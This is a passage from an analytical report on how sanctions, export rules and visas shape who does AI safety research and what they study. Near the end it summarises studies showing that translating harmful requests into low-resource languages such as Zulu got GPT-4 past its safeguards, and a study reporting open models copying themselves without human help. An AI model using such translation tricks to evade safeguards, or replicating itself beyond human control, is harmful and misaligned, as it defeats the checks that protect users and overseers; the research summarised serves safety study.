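The narrower rule also excludes people. In January 2026 ICLR accepted a paper on reconstructing engineering designs from images and text, and selected it for a talk. On 18 April the organisers rejected it because the authors had done the work at a Moscow AI institute that OFAC had put on the SDN list in 2024. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, which relies on social-media posts, adds that reviewers had not seen the affiliation because submissions are anonymous. It quotes a Russian researcher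 who says several other Russian teams have had similar trouble since NeurIPS 2025. The paper was not about safety, but the rule makes no exception for safety research.

Sanctions rules may allow conferences to do more than they currently do. In 2004 OFAC dropped a requirement that journals get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, and CU Anschutz's *International Collaborations* describes a general licence that now covers ordinary peer review and publishing with countries such as Iran and Cuba. That licence concerns countries, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for an institution on the SDN list. But in November 2024 OFAC accepted that one organiser could include sanctioned people as speakers at a conference in Beirut, according to Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation*. The law firm stresses that this depended on specific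 circumstances. Roudi suggested that NeurIPS say whether it had asked for an exemption.

An American can review an Iranian colleague's safety paper under the general licence but needs a specific licence to give a live online talk to an audience that includes people in Iran, according to the University of South Florida's *Sanctions & Embargoes*.

### Joint papers

Export law seldom stops researchers from co-writing a paper they intend to publish. The main obstacles to US-Chinese papers are conditions on research funding, sanctions checks and fear of attracting an investigation.

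American and Chinese researchers still write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). The paper's data exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign author.

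US-Chinese collaboration in AI can weaken even while China remains the largest US partner. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that this collaboration peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren of New York University reported seeing "very few, if any" such collaborations now, and told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at a large American public university described being very careful with Chinese counterparts, even though all of the work was public.

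These are personal impressions, but they fit the 2022 survey in which most scientists of Chinese descent at American universities reported feeling unsafe. They also suggest that clearer exemptions wouldn't restore many collaborations by themselves. House investigators have treated thousands of joint papers as a security concern, so a scientist who follows every rule can still appear in a congressional report.

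### Research visits and China's visa-free entry

Researchers may need permission both to leave their own country and to enter another. An American university may be unable to host a Chinese doctoral student because of where the student previously studied, and some staff at Chinese AI companies now need official approval to travel abroad. Travel to China has become easier for many people. Since 2023, China has let citizens of a growing list of countries enter without a visa, at first for 15 days and later for 30, whether or not those countries do the same for Chinese citizens.

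Cai, Liu and Wang (2025), in *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, used this change to estimate how much visas hold back joint research. They counted papers in all subjects on the preprint server arXiv that had both Chinese and foreign authors, for each month from July 2023 to November 2024. Because China added countries in batches, they could compare 15 countries that gained visa-free entry between December 2023 and July 2024, including France, Germany and Australia, with 66 that had not. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the growth in joint papers between the two groups after the change. It accounts for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given month.

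The main estimate is a coefficient of 0.134 (standard error 0.047). For a country with many joint papers, that means about 14% more of them a month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 25%. A country with 25 joint papers a month would gain three or four. The median in the data is one joint paper a month, which would rise to only about 1.2.

Direct flights and visitor numbers also rose, which supports the idea that people met more often, although the visitors include tourists. The effect was slightly weaker where researchers already wrote more conference papers together. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that conferences and visa-free travel partly substitute for each other.

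Several features weaken the study as evidence about AI safety. The coefficient was 0.085 and not statistically significant in countries with strong research systems, compared with 0.243 in countries with weaker ones. Neither the United States nor Britain, where most known safety organisations are, gained visa-free entry. The study counts papers without measuring their quality. A visa-free visit of 30 days is also too short for a three-month fellowship.

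The timing of one of the significant increases is also hard to explain. It came in the first period after the change, but a paper posted that soon probably began as a project before anyone could travel. Cai and colleagues ran many further checks, and most gave similar results. One check, which uses biology preprints, matches the main result to three decimal places in its coefficient, standard error and measure of fit. Such a match is very unlikely for a different set of papers and looks like a copying error. One of the three researchers also works at an institute of CAST, which has an interest in China's scientific exchanges.

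The result is still plausible, since a trip that needs no visa application is easier to arrange. It is best read as modest evidence that short visits lead to more joint papers, mainly with countries where such papers had been rare.

### What partners in other countries can share

Export rules matter more when partners want to share something they don't plan to publish. The table shows how the rules usually apply to an American researcher working with someone abroad.

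| What the researcher shares | Usual position under US export law |
|---|---|
| A published paper, benchmark or program | No licence |
| Draft results meant for open publication | No licence |
| An unpublished evaluation method | Usually no licence, but it depends on the subject and the recipient |
| Access to an unreleased model | Disputed, since officials treated it as an export in June 2026 |
| Weights of an unreleased model | No general control in force, but officials can require a licence for a named model |
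| Detailed answers from a weapons evaluation | May need a licence, and may also be classified |

BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations to which even ordinary American technology can't be sent without a licence. An American group could normally send an unpublished test for deception to Tsinghua University, which is not on the list, but would probably need a licence to send it to SenseTime, which is. If the group posted the test online, both could download it.

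Publishing is the simplest way to cooperate, but some tests stop working once developers can train on the questions. Partners who want to keep a test private have to check the export rules for each recipient, and a small nonprofit may decide that working with a Chinese partner isn't worth the legal fees. Sharing with government agencies in allied countries is easier because an exception in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers many exports to them, but it excludes some of the most sensitive items.

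### Joint tests by government institutes

The main body for cooperation between safety institutes is a network set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so no company had to give a foreign government access to anything secret. The testing programs they used, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are also public.

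The second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Researchers who speak those languages can do this work in their own countries.

In July 2025 members of the International Network published a third joint testing exercise. It tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members divided the work, with the EU AI Office and two others running the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI describes the aim as building common best practices for testing agents.

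This design avoids most of the legal problems. Members agree on a method and run it on their own computers, so staff don't need clearance in another country. The drawback is that none of the three exercises covered the most dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, where one institute's test answers might count as controlled technology in another country.

The institutes do their more sensitive work in smaller groups. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1. They had tested the model before its release, which required OpenAI to let a foreign government use it.

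The United States is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, but it hasn't left the network. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, to discuss automated testing. By then the network had replaced "safety" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science". Britain became its coordinator after the meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In its account of the talks, NIST (2026) says CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in them.

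The June 2026 order against Anthropic exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The order made no exception for allied governments, although Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5. When officials relaxed it, the organisations they approved were American.

Little is publicly known about how allied governments reacted. The best-known objections came from American legislators, cybersecurity experts and a customer. The British and Canadian governments might stay silent even if they disapproved, because their institutes depend on American companies for early access and on American officials for permission to keep it. To be sure of finishing a test, an institute could concentrate on models whose weights it can download, but those are usually less capable than the ones it most needs to examine.

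### Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists

Because China is not in the network, much of the contact takes place between scientists acting in a private capacity, which diplomats call track-two dialogue. The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together in several countries and published joint statements. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, participants proposed joint work on ways to verify that a country or company is keeping an agreement about AI.

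If a meeting is held in a third country such as Italy, Chinese participants don't need an American visa and Americans don't have to travel to China. This doesn't help a researcher at Alibaba or DeepSeek whose government refuses permission to travel. Professors seem to face fewer travel limits than company researchers, so the Chinese side may lack the people who know most about how their country's best models work.

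Export controls also limit what participants can say. An American can discuss published research freely, but describing unpublished controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Venice counts as an export. Most conversation about risks and policies doesn't involve such technology.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

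One paper examines four areas of possible AI cooperation between rival countries. For each area, it considers whether a joint project could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

| Area | Main risks | How partners could reduce them |
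|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn about chips or data-centre security; a rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts; develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | A country bends the standard to suit its own firms | Write down what both sides already know; avoid military subjects |
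| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to build stronger models or tampers with it | Share testing software and keep national systems separate |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also improve it; cyber and weapons tests reveal secrets | Test for false or biased answers; study what makes a test reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that it is easier to start with verification and protocols than with infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise giving up on the last two. They argue that verification can confirm a claim without discovering anything new. A tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used doesn't show a rival how to train a better model.

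The assessment is based on judgement and doesn't measure how often cooperation has leaked anything. It also deliberately leaves out how much each area would help. This omission matters because the areas rated safest are not closely related to most alignment research. For example, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without either learning how to make a model honest. Interpretability and training methods might help more, but they aren't among the four areas.

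Sceptics of cooperation with China can accept most of this analysis and still doubt that a project would stay inside the safe area once scientists began to talk. They also point out that Chinese participants may have to tell their government whatever they learn. Sceptics could add that the comparison with permissive action links is too favourable, because a lock is separate from the bomb it protects, while some safety methods, such as training on human feedback, are part of what makes a model useful.

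The objection is persuasive for joint work on unpublished training methods or cyber tests. It is much weaker for research that the partners will publish anyway, since Chinese intelligence can read the paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. On standards, Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese firms have gained from international rules they helped to write, but regard abuse of the process as the exception. The dispute is about intermediate cases, such as verification hardware, where the partners would have to understand some of each other's secrets to trust the result.

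### The US-China dialogue

Official contact has been narrower than contact between scientists. The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a new bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

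Neither of the September arrangements appears to include exchanges of researchers. An incident channel needs only officials at each end, so it can work without new visas or permission to leave China. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The September arrangements, as announced, are mostly coordination. A joint project on verification would need visas from one government, exit permission from the other for some participants, and an agreement on which unpublished results the scientists could show each other.

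## Effects on who does safety research and what they study

Border rules could leave safety research with fewer nationalities and languages, institutions in fewer places, or fewer research agendas. These losses don't always occur together. A Kenyan researcher who moves to Berkeley adds a nationality to the field there, but may work on a project that an American would otherwise have done. If a visa refusal keeps the same person in Nairobi, they may help start a new group there.

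| What might narrow | What would show that border rules caused it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities and languages | Records of whom programmes selected, who couldn't come, and why | Lists of countries, mostly without counts |
| Locations of institutions | Safety papers and jobs by country, before and after a rule changed | Papers by country, using a very broad definition of safety |
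| Research agendas | Topics chosen by similar researchers who did and didn't get visas | Counts of papers by topic, without countries |

US visa officers refuse some nationalities far more often than others. The State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* for visitor visas in fiscal year 2025 was 57.6% for Ugandans and 52.5% for Zambians, but 2.6% for Uruguayans. These figures cover tourists and business travellers as well as researchers, so they don't measure how many people safety research has lost.

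### Where fellows come from and what they do next

Many people enter the field through fellowships and short courses, but the main programmes publish little about nationality. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills that safety work requires. Its summer 2026 course received 571 applications, and 26 people completed it. They came from Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. The ARENA report on the previous course, which had 29 participants, also lists Russia and Turkey. Neither report gives the number of people from each country.

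ARENA says it selected 35 people for the summer course, but eight couldn't attend, and nine of 34 dropped out of the winter course. ARENA attributes this to "personal circumstances", which may or may not include visa problems. The summer total is uncertain because the summer report elsewhere gives the number of offers as 30.

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made about 120 offers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants by gender and race but not by nationality. Race is a poor substitute for nationality, since a Chinese American and a Chinese citizen face different visa rules.

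Recruitment may also limit who joins training courses before anyone applies for a visa. ARENA advertises mainly through its mailing list, safety groups' channels and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. A strong engineer in Lagos who doesn't follow those channels may never hear of the course.

Information about alumni is also incomplete. Six of ARENA's 26 summer participants had a full-time safety job lined up when the course ended, but all six had their offers before it began. Pivotal, a fellowship with about 25 places, lists alumni employers such as Google DeepMind and Britain's AISI in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, but not how many people went to each.

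A MATS alumni survey drew 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. Its table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at safety organisations, but its summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also shows every respondent from one recent cohort at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. None of these reports breaks down alumni's jobs by nationality, so they can't show whether a fellow from India is as likely to get a safety job as one from Britain.

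### Where safety papers are written

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts safety papers by the country of the authors' organisations. The figures below come from ETO's *AI safety* and cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Share of all safety articles | Share of highly cited articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 66% |
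| China | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| Britain | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% | 137% |

Tsinghua University has 145 highly cited safety articles, more than any other institution, compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon. Singapore ranks seventh among countries for highly cited work. No country in Africa or Latin America is in the top ten on either measure.

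By these figures, safety research is much more spread out than the dedicated safety jobs in California and London. But ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a definition that includes almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most articles. The count leaves out papers published only in Chinese and research that labs keep private, and it doesn't show authors' nationality.

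### Programmes where researchers already live

Cape Town has one of the better-documented programmes outside the main hubs. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship there from January to April 2026 on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, about one in 100 applicants got a place. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland.

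*Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, put the cost at about $20,500 a fellow and listed helping researchers who face restrictive visa rules as one of the aims. The fellows presented their research at the end of the fellowship, but the foundation didn't say in its announcement what jobs they took.

Other African programmes have less money. The volunteer-run AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* says the group lacked the staff and resources to continue several promising projects. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* sought funding for fellowships with a $12,000 stipend at ILINA, a programme for African researchers. ILINA says its alumni have joined leading fellowships and AI governance organisations.

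Condor Camp is a short introductory programme that began in Latin America. After one camp of about 25 people, six participants started the first safety groups at the South African universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two helped with evaluations for AISI, according to a Manifund report. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight, while the number worried about a lack of contacts fell only from 11 to nine. This suggests that a local camp teaches the subject more easily than it gives people a professional network.

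Figures for Latin America and India are harder to find. ARENA lists Argentina among its participants' countries for both 2026 courses, and the Cape Town fellowship had Brazilian and Indian fellows, but these people travelled abroad to take part.

American and Chinese researchers could work together at Singapore's first AI safety fellowship without visas for each other's countries. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* lists mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan and Oxford. The fellowship offered S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing for each project. It was due to end on 4 December 2026, so it has no alumni record yet.

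London is both a regional centre for safety research and a destination for migrants. ARENA and Pivotal use the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace that received £1,268,000 from the American funder Open Philanthropy, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). Someone who lives in Britain can attend their programmes without a visa, but an applicant from Nairobi needs permission to enter the country.

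### Remote fellowships and grants

SPAR, a part-time remote fellowship, reaches more countries than any of the residential programmes. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, reports that 309 participants from 55 countries worked on 80 projects in autumn 2025. The next round offered more than 130 three-month projects, according to SPAR. Kairos says some participants have received full-time job offers but doesn't say how many.

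Residential programmes are more cautious about remote work. Pivotal allows it only in exceptional circumstances. MATS fellows work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor's preference.

UK AISI's Alignment Project, whose grants also let researchers work without moving abroad, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 of them. The winners came from only eight countries, perhaps because the strongest proposals came from there, or because most of the applications did. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was coming, but the institute's page, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

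Access to computing power depends mostly on money. MATS gives each fellow a $12,000 computing budget wherever they work. In the Cape Town appeal, computing made up 2% of the budgeted costs, or about $410 a fellow, though the company Lambda later donated processor time. A few hundred dollars pays for experiments on small public models but not for much training of large ones.

Access to unreleased models is harder to arrange remotely. A lab could let a fellow in Cape Town study a model's internals through a secure server, but it would have to trust the connection and check whether it needed an export licence to do so. Remote fellows therefore work mainly with models that anyone can download or use. Most independent researchers in Berkeley do too, so moving to California improves access mainly if it leads to a job or partnership with a lab.

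### Whether place changes the questions

The clearest case of English-speaking researchers missing something comes from tests in other languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used an automatic translator to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, which on its own would have suggested that the safeguards worked, but it helped with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79%.

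In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful answers in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are poor evidence of how current models behave.

Deng's team included researchers at Alibaba's laboratory in Singapore, while Yong's worked at Brown University in Rhode Island. Both used publicly available models, and the Brown team didn't need Zulu speakers. Someone who speaks a neglected language is probably more likely to think of testing it, but they can do so from their own country if they can't get a visa to work abroad.

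Well-known safety papers from China mostly address the same questions as American ones. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, describes training one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for harm, then using both to train a chatbot. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University, reports that two models that anyone could download copied themselves onto a computer without human help in 50% and 90% of trials. American labs were already testing for this danger.

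These examples may exaggerate the similarity, because Chinese researchers who write in English for an international audience have reason to choose topics that audience recognises. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) finds that the United States and China have long formed separate poles in co-authorship and citation. Its data cover AI in general, and two groups that seldom cite each other can still study the same problem.

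In Africa, what researchers study seems to depend on who sets the agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation guided the research in Cape Town, where one fellow built a test of whether AI agents know when to share private information, a project that could equally have been done in Berkeley. ILINA, by contrast, asks its governance fellows for work that could help African policymakers, including data on how AI affects African countries. Part of the difference is that policy research is more tied to place than technical research. At a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Ambassador Philip Thigo raised concerns that technical safety papers rarely address, such as systems that make African countries dependent on foreign suppliers or take their data while the profits go elsewhere.

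### Shared blind spots or shared funders

Some critics argue that researchers concentrated in a few cities will share blind spots. People who train in the same building and hear the same speakers may agree about which dangers matter without noticing the ones they have overlooked. ARENA's participants often said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. Those conversations help newcomers find work, but they can also give them a narrow view of the field.

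*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence that safety research gives little attention to race and direct harm to society. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

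The method produces some of this gap. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper on racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics. The result still shows that papers rarely cover both subjects, but it can't show that geography is the reason. Silva and Oduro don't compare papers by country, and safety researchers might neglect race to the same extent in China and the United States.

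The main reply to the blind-spot argument is that funding and access to models shape research agendas more than researchers' nationalities do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified 2,328 safety papers from three leading conferences. Interpretability, alignment training, resistance to attacks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) made up 73% of them. Acknowledgements credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next most-credited philanthropic funder in ten. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made more than $150 million in technical safety grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. It has supported both AI Safety South Africa and the London workspace.

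Mentors shape research agendas too. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS had 87 prospective mentors who wanted 223 fellows between them, but only 80 places. It chose among the mentors partly by asking experts which research directions were best. Applicants then chose from the same list of mentors, whatever country they came from. SPAR's participants come from 55 countries, but they also join projects that mentors have proposed.

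Employers also influence what researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and model testing, and gave little attention to governance or to harm after release. Companies have the models and need to test them before selling them, regardless of where their researchers come from.

Funding can't explain everything, though. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of the total, and roughly three-quarters of the papers have no traceable tie to any safety organisation or funder. The effects of funding and location are also hard to separate, because the largest funder and most of the labs are in the same few cities as the researchers. A funder in San Francisco may share the blind spots of researchers there and pass them on to researchers in Cape Town.

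The reply seems somewhat stronger, mainly because researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and Cape Town have chosen questions so similar to those studied in Berkeley. If it is right, easier visas would bring more nationalities into the field without changing its topics much, and grants that let people outside the hubs choose their own questions would change them more. But this rests on a handful of examples, and the language tests show that studying one neglected question can expose a serious failure. The conference data are public, so someone could add the authors' countries and check whether topics differ more between countries or between funders. Isolating the effect of visas would also require fellowships to release records of the people they selected who never arrived.
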